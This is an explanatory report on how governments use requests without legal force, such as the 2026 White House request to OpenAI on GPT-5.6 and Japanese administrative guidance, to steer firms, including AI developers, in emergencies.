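# Government requests without legal force: how states steer AI developers in emergencies

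## What is a government request without legal force, and how does it differ from an order?

In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to give its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before releasing it to everyone else. No law required OpenAI to agree, but it did. In its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

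Governments often ask large companies to do things the law does not require, and did so long before AI became a concern. In Japan, the Minister of Posts and Telecommunications once asked every television station to stop broadcasting after midnight to save energy. According to *Administrative Guidance in Japan (Gyosei-Shido)*, the minister had no statutory authority to ask this and the stations had no duty to comply, yet all of them usually went off the air between midnight and 2 a.m. Such a request can be called a *non-statutory instrument*, a general name for any request, warning, advisory, summons or voluntary agreement by which a government seeks conduct that no law in force requires of the firm.

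An order normally rests on a law that obliges the firm to do what the official wants, refusing it normally carries a legal penalty, and a court can normally review it and strike it down. A pure request involves no such obligation or penalty, and a court usually can't strike it down, because the official has decided nothing that a court could annul.

By these tests, the GPT-5.6 request was a request, not an order. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks for voluntary cooperation on the most capable models and says that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6, a White House official objected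 that the administration had given no approval, since OpenAI needed none. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Gold's CNN story, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Both accounts can be true, because the tests cover only legal obligation, and a firm can wait for government approval even when the law doesn't require it.

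The third test is the least clear-cut, because American courts hear some complaints about informal pressure, at least where speech is at stake. Lakier (2026) recounts in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that the Supreme Court held in 1963 that informal censorship can violate the Constitution, and in 2024 unanimously held that officials may not threaten regulatory sanctions to make companies cut ties with an advocacy group they dislike. But someone has to know about the pressure and be willing to sue. Calvert (2026) points out in *The JAWBONE Act* that a statute is public and can be challenged promptly, whereas officials tend to apply informal pressure through emails, private phone calls and closed meetings.

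### What different countries call it

Japanese law calls such requests *gyosei shido*, or administrative guidance. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) defines this as guidance, recommendations or advice by which an agency seeks some action from specified persons without exercising public authority.

The American term for such requests is *jawboning*. Lakier defines it as officials using informal means to press others, usually companies, into actions that the officials either cannot compel or do not want to compel. An official may therefore have the formal power to order an action and still choose to ask for it informally. The word now refers mostly to pressure over online speech and tends to carry an accusation, though *Jawboning and the First Amendment*, published by the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, accepts that some of this persuading and cajoling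 is a legitimate part of governing.

In Britain, such a request is usually called *moral suasion* or, when it comes from the Bank of England, "the Governor's eyebrows", because a raised eyebrow is supposed to be enough.

China has the *yuetan*, or administrative interview, in which officials call a company in to discuss what they think it is doing wrong. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes the interview as somewhere between guidance and investigation, with no direct legal effect, though it often precedes stronger enforcement. A Chinese study of interviews with internet companies, *回应性监管视角下互联网行政约谈的实践检视与制度反思*, lists administrative punishment among their results. A company called to an interview therefore has good reason to treat it as the possible start of a case, whereas most American firms would not see a call from the federal government that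 way.

### From a public appeal to a threat

Requests vary a good deal in strength, depending mainly on how precisely they specify the firm and the act, and on how much the firm would lose by refusing.

The weakest kind of request is a public appeal. An official gives a speech asking an industry for restraint, or criticises a company by name, and the company can ignore it if it accepts some bad press. A private call is harder to ignore, because the official has picked out one person and expects an answer. On 24 June 2026 Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. That account comes from an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), and private calls rarely leave better evidence.

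A summons to a meeting comes next, and it can be mild or pointed. In a mild case in May 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy, briefed AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic on the coming executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. MLex's *Chinese authorities summon ByteDance over AI assistant in new ZTE smartphone* (2025) describes a more pointed case, in which officials called in TikTok's owner over an assistant that acts on the user's behalf, mainly because of concerns about cybersecurity and data security.

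A written advisory records the government's view where a board or a court can later find it. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, warned on its website that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The government urged organisations to move to newer standards. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other large firms endorsed the guidance in a joint statement. The advice named a specific technical change but was addressed to nearly everyone.

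In a negotiated voluntary agreement, the firm also signs. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A year later, SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that the two companies had signed memorandums giving the institute, a federal testing body, access to new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the memorandums did not make the testing transparent to the public and left out some frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the highest level of general capability).

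The strongest kind of request carries a *backstop threat*, meaning that the firm may face the use of a formal power or some other loss if it refuses. Lakier's example is President Kennedy, whose critics accused him in the early 1960s of using the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to hold steel companies to an agreement not to raise prices.

A request can carry an unspoken threat, which makes it hard to classify. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, because the Commerce Department had just used them against Anthropic. Axios' source gave a gentler account of the GPT-5.6 request, saying that the government stepped in because the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, and that it had not become more heavy-handed. The libertarian Cato Institute (2022) called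 the line between a demand and a request blurry and often subjective. That seems right for a request that reaches one company about two weeks after its competitor received an order.

The ranking is loose in any case. A Chinese summons may well weigh more than an American memorandum with two signatures on it.

### Where formal powers begin

A *formal power* is a legal authority to issue an order that a penalty or a court can enforce. In the most familiar kind, a regulator attaches conditions to a bank's or a broadcaster's licence and can take the licence away if the holder breaks them. American AI developers have no such federal licence, so officials who want a model held back cannot add a condition to one. Another kind is emergency production power. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them ahead of other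 customers' orders. This power helps a government that needs more of something, but is less obviously suited to making a company stop.

An *export-control order* is a binding Commerce Department order that requires a company to get a licence before it gives foreign persons a product or technology. On 12 June 2026 the department imposed one on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and, by HSF Kramer's account, gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not restrict Fable 5 to US citizens, so it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. This case differs from the GPT-5.6 case on all three tests: the company had a legal duty, it faced penalties for breach, and there was an official act to challenge in court. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

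The form and tone of a government communication are a poor guide to whether it is a request or an order. An angry presidential speech may have no legal force. The Commerce Department's export-control office, however, can write to a single company to say that a particular product now needs a licence. HSF Kramer calls these "is informed" letters an informal tool. The procedure is informal, but the licence requirement legally binds the recipient.

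In a mixed case, a statute authorises the request but attaches no penalty to refusal. Under British banking law, for example, the Bank of England may request information from bankers and make recommendations to them if it thinks this necessary in the public interest. A banker who declines has not, at that point, disobeyed an order. But the same provision allows the Bank, with the Treasury's authorisation, to issue directions that give effect to the request. The Bank's initial request is still a request on the first two tests, but on the third it is closer to an order, because a court can at least consider whether the Bank kept within the provision. The banker can also read in the provision what may follow, which OpenAI could not do in June 2026.

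Executive Order 14409 resembles this mixed case, although it is a presidential order rather than a statute. It tells federal agencies to design a framework under which developers may show the government models that the NSA's director designates for their advanced cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order imposes duties only on the agencies, so the scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

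### What makes an emergency, and what officials can ask for

Many requests are routine. In this report, an emergency is a situation in which officials have little time, the facts are uncertain, and the possible harm is large.

Ordinary rulemaking is slow compared with the time available. Congress had stalled on AI with midterm elections approaching, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*. For agency rules, Japan's Administrative Procedure Act normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft, with an exception for urgent cases. The executive order of 2 June gave American agencies 60 days to build their review framework, but OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready in under four weeks. Speed alone does not favour a request over an order, though, because orders can also be fast, as the 90 minutes that Anthropic got shows. Requests matter most where no existing power covers what officials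 want done, or where officials doubt that one does.

An order usually needs a legal basis that officials can defend, such as a broken rule or a product that meets a statutory definition, but officials can make a request because they are worried about a risk. This difference matters when the facts are uncertain. In OpenAI's own tests, for example, GPT-5.6 found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not autonomously produce a complete working exploit. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, but added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model.

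The harm has to be bad enough that waiting for proof looks like the worse mistake. The encryption warning of December 2026 is a borderline case. The NSA and two other government bodies judged that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat, yet the NSA also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. The stakes were high and the facts unsettled, but no one knew how much time remained.

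A frontier developer can do only so many things in such a situation, and safety requests mostly come down to six:

- Delay a release. This is the easiest response to undo. Altman hoped to release GPT-5.6 widely a couple of weeks after the preview began.
- Restrict access, for instance through a *limited preview*, the release of a model to a small approved group before any public release. OpenAI complained that this keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others.
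- Withdraw a model that people already use. Anthropic did this in June 2026, though under an order. The cost lands on customers at once, as Legion's Canadian staff discovered.
- Pause training or research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, and Lausson (2026), in *La NSA ne veut pas qu'OpenAI et Anthropic aillent trop loin*, both relay a New York Times report that the NSA asked for such a pause in late 2026. Faisal adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with it. The report rests on unnamed people, and neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it when Faisal wrote.
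- Share information, which can mean access to an unreleased model, test results, or software flaws that the model has found.
- Repair harm to third parties, for example by warning the owner of a computer system that an AI agent has broken into and helping to secure it. Executive Order 14409 sets up a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with industry, to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It makes no provision for compensating anyone.

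## Why do firms comply with requests they could refuse?

Delaying a release postpones revenue, withdrawing a model angers paying customers, and a company that hands over test results may regret it later. A firm that agrees when it could legally refuse therefore usually has a reason beyond politeness. Often it has several and may not say which one mattered, but the evidence left behind depends on the reason.

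### What a firm may lose by refusing

The plainest reason is that the government can threaten firms with action in the same field as the request. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including their customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC had made no rule requiring this. Its enforcement staff then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, recounts that in less than a month the company signed a settlement and made a "voluntary" payment of $15,000, without admitting any wrongdoing. If a threat of this kind explains compliance, firms should comply more readily after an agency pursues one of them, and less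 readily after a court narrows the agency's powers. Brito thinks the rest of the industry took the case as a warning, though he gives no figures to show this.

Officials can also link the request to an unrelated power, such as a permit, a contract or a quota. In *Privatized Regulation*, Upham (1996) describes how Taiji Sato, the owner of a chain of Japanese petrol stations, arranged in December 1984 to import 3,000 kilolitres of gasoline and sell it at 10 percent below the going price. The law required him only to notify the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). An official there objected that imports would undermine national policy, and Sato replied that he would leave national policy to others.

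The tanker docked in late December. On 4 January Sato's bank manager came to his office in tears and withdrew the financing, apparently because the Ministry of Finance had advised banks not to lend to companies that defied national policy. Without credit Sato could not pay the customs duties due three days later. He signed a promise not to import gasoline, and a leading member of the domestic refiners' cartel bought the cargo.

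Linkage is visible when the government penalises a firm on a matter unrelated to the request. If linkage explains compliance, firms that need little from the government should also refuse more often. Sanko Steamship, a Japanese shipping company, gave up subsidised government loans in the 1950s because the terms bound it to government controls. Miwa and Ramseyer report in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (2002) that Sanko flouted government policy and still grew faster than any of its competitors.

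A firm may also comply to head off a new law. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, calls this "second-order" control, in which legislators give an industry incentives to adopt the conduct they want and the industry writes the rules. In the published version, Halfteck (2008) finds such threats in fields including cybersecurity, executive pay and car pollution, and classifies them as explicit, implicit or anticipatory. In his model, a threat works only if firms believe that the legislators mean it and that the law is likely enough to pass. Self-restraint should therefore grow as a bill gains support and fade if the bill dies. Congress was stalled on AI in 2026, so threatening federal legislation probably gave American officials less leverage than it otherwise would have.

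But a new law binds the whole industry, so each firm would like the others to make the sacrifice that prevents it. Sato's defiance ended in December 1985, when the Japanese parliament passed a law that in effect reserved gasoline imports for the existing refiners.

### What a firm may gain by agreeing

A firm may accept a request to improve its reputation with customers, employees and officials, even when nobody would punish a refusal. The best evidence for this motive would be a firm that accepts a public request after ignoring the same request in private. A joint statement, like the one in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed the government's encryption advice, is weaker evidence, because firms would issue one whether they wanted credit for agreeing or simply agreed.

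A firm may also comply because it trusts the government's private information. An intelligence agency may know about an attack that it is not free to describe, and a firm that believes the warning has its own reasons to avoid the harm. If this is why it complies, the firm should respond more to briefings than to threats, and more to agencies whose past warnings proved right.

But agencies do not always know more than the firms. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, wrote to 78 American retailers about clothes labelled as bamboo that might be rayon. Brito points out that the letter gave no sign that the agency had evidence against the recipients. A retailer that pulled the clothes from sale can hardly have done so because it trusted the agency to know more than it did.

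The last reason is coordination. A company might be willing to slow down only if its competitors did too, and a request to the whole industry gives each firm some assurance that the others will. This motive is clearest when the industry itself seeks the request. In the early 1970s, Japanese oil refiners agreed to cut output and fix prices, then asked MITI to enforce the agreement. Miwa and Ramseyer recount that prosecutors charged the refiners despite the ministry's part in the scheme, and that Japan's Supreme Court upheld most of the criminal convictions in 1984.

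### A simple rule, with invented numbers

These reasons fit into a rough decision rule. A firm complies when

*C* < *p* × *L* + *R* + *K*

where *C* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance of retaliation as the firm sees it, *L* is the loss that retaliation would bring, *R* is the benefit to its reputation, and *K* is the benefit of coordination. An unwelcome law counts as one form of retaliation. Trust in the government's information lowers *C*, because a firm that believes the warning expects to lose something by going ahead.

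Suppose the government asks an AI developer to delay a model by a month. The figures here are invented. The delay costs the firm $20 million in lost revenue, and competitors who release in the meantime take customers worth another $40 million, so *C* is $60 million. The firm sees a 10 percent chance of retaliation that would cost it $300 million, for an expected loss of $30 million. It values the boost to its reputation at $10 million.

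| Invented case ($ million) | *C* | *p* × *L* | *R* | *K* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government asks only this firm | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 against 40: refuse |
| The government asks every firm, and each will wait only if the others do | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 60 against 80: comply |
| The government asks every firm, and the rivals will wait whatever this firm does | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 against 40: refuse |

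When the government asks only one firm to wait, the firm refuses, though it would comply if it put the chance of retaliation above one in six. If its rivals wait too, they don't take its customers, which saves it $40 million. If it doubts that they will wait, it has to discount this saving, and it complies only if it thinks they are more likely than not to wait.

In the last row, the rivals wait whatever the firm does, so the firm can release alone and take customers worth $40 million from them. Complying means giving that up, which brings the cost back to $60 million, so the firm refuses. Asking every firm to wait therefore helps only if each one thinks that its own refusal would lead the others to stop waiting.

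The rule is crude because it treats a small chance of ruin as no worse than its average cost, and few boards see ruin that way. It also assumes that complying protects the firm. Buckyballs were a desk toy made of small magnets, which some children had swallowed. In 2010 the American consumer-safety regulator contacted the maker because the toy's age label no longer met a new standard. The company changed its labels, added warnings and worked with the agency on a voluntary recall. By Brito's account, the agency's threats still drove it out of business. So *p* should be the amount by which refusing raises the chance of retaliation, which can be small if the agency is likely to act against the firm anyway.

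### Sumitomo Metal against the ministry, 1965

The most famous refusal in the literature on Japanese industry came from Sumitomo Metal, one of the country's six largest steelmakers. Miwa and Ramseyer reconstructed it from newspapers of the time.

Demand for steel fell in early 1965, and the six companies discussed cutting production together. On 12 July their presidents agreed to limit output from July to September to 90 percent of their rate between the previous October and March. Sumitomo had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others. It wanted a quota that excluded exports, but it accepted the plan for the time being.

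Accounts differ on MITI's role at this stage. In a 1987 book, Upham wrote that a MITI bureau had asked the industry's trade association to organise a cartel by the end of June. Miwa and Ramseyer say the companies approached MITI, hoping its endorsement would protect them from antitrust prosecution and make each of them keep to the agreement.

By November the other five still had not conceded on exports, and Sumitomo announced that it would no longer cooperate. MITI told it to cut production to the level the others wanted. Sumitomo answered that the companies should settle production cuts among themselves. On 19 November MITI's vice-minister, Shigeru Sahashi, announced that the ministry would limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which a steelmaker needs for its blast furnaces. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

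This was pure linkage, since MITI had no statutory power over steel output but did control coal imports. The threat was weaker than it sounded, however, because Sumitomo had two months' supply of coal in reserve and planned to produce only about 10 percent more than its quota. If MITI allowed it just enough coal for the quota, the reserve would cover the difference for twenty months. To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut the allocation by a third, and Sumitomo said that it would then import pig iron, which needed no permission. Miwa and Ramseyer also found no earlier case in which MITI had used its trade powers to enforce an unrelated policy.

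MITI never carried out the threat to the point of hurting production. The ministry gave Sumitomo all the coal the company needed to meet its quota, and in early December said it would consider leaving exports out of the quota. The two sides settled in January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its October–December quota by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry ignored the exports and took only the remaining 33,000 tons off Sumitomo's next allocation. That August Sumitomo's president said the company would not comply with any limits that continued into October, and MITI ended them at the end of the month.

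Many scholars have presented this as an example of ministry power. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, whose *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) gave the economic bureaucracy much of the credit for Japan's growth, wrote that MITI had won and Sumitomo had backed down. He considered control over foreign exchange, which gave MITI control over imports, the most important instrument the ministry ever had. In Upham's 1987 account, Sumitomo's president spent December visiting the other steelmakers to promise future cooperation.

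John Haley, a legal scholar, drew the opposite conclusion from the evidence. He wrote that Sumitomo forced MITI to retract the coal measure and won a larger share of production. In his view, reflected in the title of his 1991 book *Authority Without Power*, ministries relied on guidance because they often lacked the legal power to do anything else, and their results depended on the firms' consent.

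Haley seems closer to the truth about the outcome of this case. Sumitomo got its main demand, and even Johnson granted that its export quota rose, though the company accepted the 33,000-ton deduction and remained under the limits until August. The other five steelmakers are at least as instructive, because they already wanted the cuts and needed no threat.

Miwa and Ramseyer go too far in concluding that firms could often safely ignore Japanese officials, and could sue and win if officials tried to force them. Sato had every legal right to import gasoline, but informal advice to his bank stopped him within days. Upham also describes how Japanese towns withheld water and permits from builders who ignored their planning guidance. The courts eventually sided with the builders, but by then most builders had complied for a decade or more. Upham suspects that fighting was harder, or complying more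 beneficial, than it appears from outside.

Upham offers a way to reconcile the two camps. He argues that guidance worked best where it helped an industry run a cartel, because the members earned more by cooperating than by acting alone. Much of what looks like obedience to a powerful ministry was consent from firms that profited by complying.

### Should agencies rule by threat?

Firms may comply partly out of fear, and the law professor Tim Wu thinks officials are sometimes justified in using it. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) argues that threats are best justified when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, and are much harder to justify in a settled industry. A formal rule made too early may lock a bad guess into law for years, but if the agency does nothing, the industry's habits may become difficult to change before the public has any say. A threat is quick, and in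 Wu's view an agency can usually retract it if it proves unnecessary. He adds that some companies may prefer informal dealings to the paralysis of a formal process.

Brito replies that Wu offers a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can investigate, hold workshops or publish a notice of inquiry, and American law already provides for emergency rulemaking. He also argues that Wu's main condition for using threats undermines the case for them, because officials who know too little about a new industry to write a good rule can't make a good threat either, and a mistake in either costs the firm money. Wu says a company can test a threat by ignoring it, but Brito points to warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. The agency has sometimes advised government buyers not to deal with a company until it resolves the complaint, and has argued in court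 that it is too early to challenge a letter alone.

Brito bases this argument on the rule of law. He agrees with the economist Friedrich Hayek that people can plan only if they know in advance how officials will use their power. Wu lists uses of threats that he considers abusive, including attempts to get around explicit limits set by Congress, but only the officials themselves enforce the list. Brito thinks Wu's own example belongs on it, because courts later found that the FCC lacked the authority to regulate the internet as Powell's speech had done.

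Brito is persuasive about ordinary regulation, and the Madison River case gives Wu little support because it didn't need an urgent answer. Brito's alternatives are less convincing in an emergency. An inquiry does not stop a release due next week, and an agency can't use emergency rulemaking if it has no statutory authority over the product. Wu's argument is strongest under these conditions, but they are also when officials are most likely to be wrong and firms have the least chance to prove it.

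### When firms refuse

Firms are most likely to refuse when compliance is expensive. The production cut suited Sumitomo's rivals, but Sumitomo would have had to leave idle some of the new equipment it had paid for.

A weak threat makes refusal even less risky, and threats weaken as governments give up the powers that back them. Japan let 44 percent of its imports by volume enter without restriction in 1960 and 92 percent in 1963, which left MITI with far fewer goods to withhold. A firm can also make itself harder to threaten. Tokyo Steel, an independent producer that defied MITI's production cartels for decades, had no debt, so officials could not pressure it through its banks as they had pressured Sato.

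Public support also affects whether firms comply. When MITI sought legal power to enforce its cartels, Tokyo Steel had the support of the competition authority, most opposition parties, a leading business newspaper and leaders of the construction industry. Sato got little attention outside the foreign press. A firm may also expect the public to support it if the request becomes known, as the American telephone company Qwest could when it reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records.

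Finally, firms are more likely to refuse if their rivals remain free to act. OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, but a developer that expects a competitor to release a similar model the same week has much more to lose by waiting. A firm may still refuse even when its rivals are bound. By the late 1980s Tokyo Steel was the only independent firm of its kind still outside the cartel, and Upham notes that it could profit from the cartel's restraint without sharing in it.

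## How does administrative guidance work in Japan?

Japanese officials gave administrative guidance for decades before any general statute set rules for it. No such statute existed when MITI quarrelled with Sumitomo Metal in 1965, or when towns withheld permits from builders. Parliament passed one, the Administrative Procedure Act, in 1993. Because the Act names the practice and sets out how officials must conduct it, Japan is an unusually good place to compare what officials are allowed to do with what they actually do. Ministries still rely on guidance, including with AI companies.

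### What the Act requires of officials

Japan's Administrative Procedure Act deals with guidance in one short chapter. Article 32 requires officials to stay strictly within their own agency's responsibilities and rely solely on voluntary cooperation. They must not treat anyone worse for refusing. MITI's threat to limit Sumitomo's coal imports would be hard to reconcile with that rule today.

The Act allows more threats than Article 32 suggests. Article 34 bars officials from forcing a firm to comply by hinting that they might use a licensing power when they can't use it in that case or don't intend to. If an official does suggest that the agency could use such a power, Article 35 requires him to name the legal provision, the conditions it sets and the reason the case meets them. An official can still warn a firm that it will lose its licence for a genuine breach unless it corrects the breach.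 At least on paper, the firm would then lose its licence for the breach rather than for refusing the guidance.

Article 35 also requires officials to tell the firm what they want, why they want it and who is responsible for the request. If they make the request orally, the firm can ask for these details in writing. Officials must supply them unless this would cause "extraordinary administrative inconvenience", they want something done on the spot, or they have already put the same request in writing. When an agency plans to give the same guidance to many firms, Article 36 requires it to draw up guidelines first and normally to publish them.

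A firm can show a written statement to a court, a shareholder or a competition authority. But asking for one signals that the firm may be preparing for a dispute, so a company that deals with the same ministry every week might be reluctant to ask.

A 2014 amendment added Article 36-2, which lets a firm ask an agency to stop guidance that does not meet the legal requirements. The agency must investigate as necessary and stop the guidance if it agrees. But the right applies only to guidance that rests on a statute and asks the firm to correct a breach of the law, and the firm loses it if the agency has already heard its side through a formal procedure. The firm must also complain to the same agency that gave the guidance. The television stations that went off the air at midnight could not have used this right, because the minister's request had no basis in statute and they had broken no law.

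Under Article 36-3, anyone who believes that a firm is breaking the law can likewise ask the responsible agency to issue an order or statutory guidance against it.

The Act exempts from these rules any requests that police, coast guard officers and certain other officials make at the scene of a danger to public health or safety. It also exempts guidance whose express purpose is to collect information that an agency needs for its work, so a ministry that asked an AI developer for test results would probably not have to follow the chapter. The largest exemption is for local governments, which give a great deal of guidance to builders, shops and restaurants. The chapter also sets no penalty for an official who ignores it.

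### How long can officials hold up a permit?

Under the Act, a firm may refuse to follow guidance, but an agency that controls a permit can harm a firm that refuses by leaving its application undecided. The leading case began in October 1972, when a company applied to build a block of flats in Shinagawa, a ward of Tokyo. It could not lawfully start work without a building confirmation, an official finding that its plans met the building rules. The law gave officials 21 days to decide on a building of this kind, as the Supreme Court of Japan explained in its 1985 judgment. The deadline was meant to spare applicants trouble in raising money and in finding somewhere to live or trade during the works.

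Neighbours complained that the flats would block their sunlight. Tokyo's officials urged the company to settle with them, and the company met the neighbours more than ten times. In February 1973, with the talks deadlocked, Tokyo announced a plan for new height limits. It asked builders with pending applications to redesign their projects to fit, and said it would withhold confirmation until they had settled with their neighbours. On 1 March the company complained to the board that hears building appeals and demanded a decision. It kept talking to the neighbours, agreed to pay them compensation, and received its confirmation in early April.

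The company sued Tokyo for the delay. The Supreme Court held that officials may hold an application past the deadline for a reasonable time while the applicant goes along with the guidance. Once the applicant has seriously and clearly said that it will no longer cooperate and wants an answer, further delay is unlawful. The Court made an exception for cases where the public interest is so strong that the applicant's refusal would offend an ordinary sense of justice. It treated the complaint of 1 March as a clear refusal and dismissed both sides' appeals, so Tokyo remained liable for the delay after that date.

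The builder won, but the ruling puts little burden on agencies. The 21 days had run out in mid-November. Tokyo held the application for another three and a half months without liability, because the company's continued attendance at meetings counted as consent. Tokyo had to pay only for the last month or so. A firm that wants its deadline enforced has to refuse openly and early, which is awkward if it expects to need another permit from the same office.

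Article 33 of the Act now contains a similar rule. Once an applicant has made clear that it will not follow guidance to change or withdraw an application, officials must not obstruct its rights by continuing the guidance. But the Act exempts local governments, so a builder in the same position in Shinagawa today would have to rely on the 1985 ruling or a local ordinance.

### Does following guidance excuse a breach of the law?

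A firm that complies can also get into trouble, especially if officials want competitors to act together. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* describes how, after the American-led occupation ended in 1952, Japan came to widely legalise or tolerate cartels, partly through administrative guidance. The oil companies in the price-fixing case therefore had some reason to think they were safe, and in February 1984 the Supreme Court of Japan had to decide how far the ministry's guidance protected them.

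The judgment describes how MITI guided oil prices after oil-exporting countries began a series of large price increases in the autumn of 1970. In February 1971 MITI told the president of the oil industry's association how companies should pass on the extra cost, and told them to contact the ministry before raising prices. That spring it made them absorb ten cents a barrel and issued figures for how much the price of each product could rise. After that it mostly avoided setting figures, but it turned down increases that conflicted with its policy and insisted on seeing data for the whole industry.

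The companies did not always do as MITI asked. In June 1973 the ministry approved a price increase for July and then asked for a month's delay, partly because parliament was in session, and the industry waited. In September MITI asked the companies to withdraw a price increase for household kerosene. The chairman of the association's sales committee refused, and the two sides agreed to freeze the price at its end-of-September level.

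Meanwhile, the companies' sales executives reached five agreements between January and November 1973 on how much to raise the price of each product and when. Two companies with foreign shareholders stayed away because they feared the Fair Trade Commission, Japan's competition authority, but the others told them the results each time. The executives kept no minutes and excluded the association's staff because the commission had caught the association over an earlier price increase.

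The Court first found the guidance itself lawful, although the statute on the oil industry gave no direct basis for it. It set three conditions for guidance of this kind:

- Circumstances must make it necessary.
- Officials must use methods that society would generally accept as reasonable.
- It must not in substance defeat the ultimate aims of competition law, which the Court took to be the interests of consumers and the healthy, democratic development of the economy.

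MITI met these conditions because it was trying to hold prices down in what the Court called an emergency, and the formal tools in the oil statute could not have done that. The Court added that an agreement companies make to cooperate with lawful guidance can be lawful even if it looks like a breach of competition law.

The executives could not rely on that principle. The Court accepted that the companies could hardly raise prices without MITI's approval and had to pool their figures to get it, so they were free to agree on the highest increase they would request. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that they jointly asked MITI to allow increases of up to 1,000 yen a kilolitre, and MITI agreed. Each company would then have had to decide alone how much to add, if anything. The executives had instead agreed that every company would raise its prices to the full limit on a set date. In its guidance,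 MITI had capped prices but had not asked the companies to raise them together, so the Court refused to treat the agreement as cooperation with the ministry.

The Court did acquit two companies and one executive. One of the companies had disappeared in a merger, and the Court held that its successor could not inherit its criminal liability. The other was the smallest seller, with at most 1.5 percent of the market. It had to negotiate the terms of most of its sales with trading houses, so it could not keep to the agreed prices and often didn't. It had also ignored MITI's request to wait a month. The ministry let this pass, apparently because it could tolerate a holdout too small to affect the market as long as the large companies complied.

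The executives also argued that they lacked criminal intent because they believed they were following the ministry's guidance. The Court thought the evidence showed that they knew they were breaking the law. The executives cited a related case about production limits, in which the Tokyo High Court had found no criminal intent and acquitted the oil association and two other defendants in 1980. The Supreme Court said only that the facts were different. A firm asked to hold back together with its rivals therefore can't know in advance whether the request will protect it. It is safest if it does exactly what officials asked and no more, and has the request in writing.

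### Eight days at Hamaoka

A major test of administrative guidance came in 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March. On 6 May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan announced that the government had asked Chubu Electric Power, the country's third-largest electricity company, to stop every reactor at its Hamaoka plant on the coast southwest of Tokyo. *Kan asks that Hamaoka nuke plant shut down* reports that reactors 4 and 5 were to stop immediately and reactor 3, already offline for inspection, was to stay off. The shutdown was to last until the company had built a planned breakwater and taken longer-term safety measures.

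A panel under the education and science ministry had estimated an 87 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the surrounding Tokai region within thirty years, and this was Kan's main evidence. If that risk is spread evenly over the thirty years, the chance of such an earthquake during a three-year shutdown is roughly 18 percent (1 − 0.13^(1/10)), which is high for an event that could cause a second nuclear disaster. The estimate did not cover how likely the earthquake was to damage the reactors, and Chubu and its critics disagreed about that.

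Kan seems to have had no power to order the shutdown. The Independent reported that legal experts had told the media a prime minister had no authority to stop power plants from operating. But within hours of Kan's request, company sources were saying that Chubu planned to comply, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric plans to stop Hamaoka nuclear power plant* (2011). The board held an extraordinary meeting on Saturday without reaching a decision, then agreed when it met again on Monday 9 May, according to the Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011). The company began shutting down the reactors on 13 May and finished the next day, eight days after Kan spoke.

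A request can therefore work very fast, even on a large company with a lot to lose. Chubu's reasons for agreeing are harder to establish. *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* (World Nuclear News, 2011) reports that the company, while agreeing, said the plant already had adequate protection against tsunamis, so it can't simply have trusted the government's view of the danger. Refusing had probably become too risky, for reasons Kan didn't need to mention. He had made the request in public, two months after Fukushima, and if a tsunami had then struck the plant, the whole country would have known that Chubu had refused. The company also depended on the state for permission to run its reactors.

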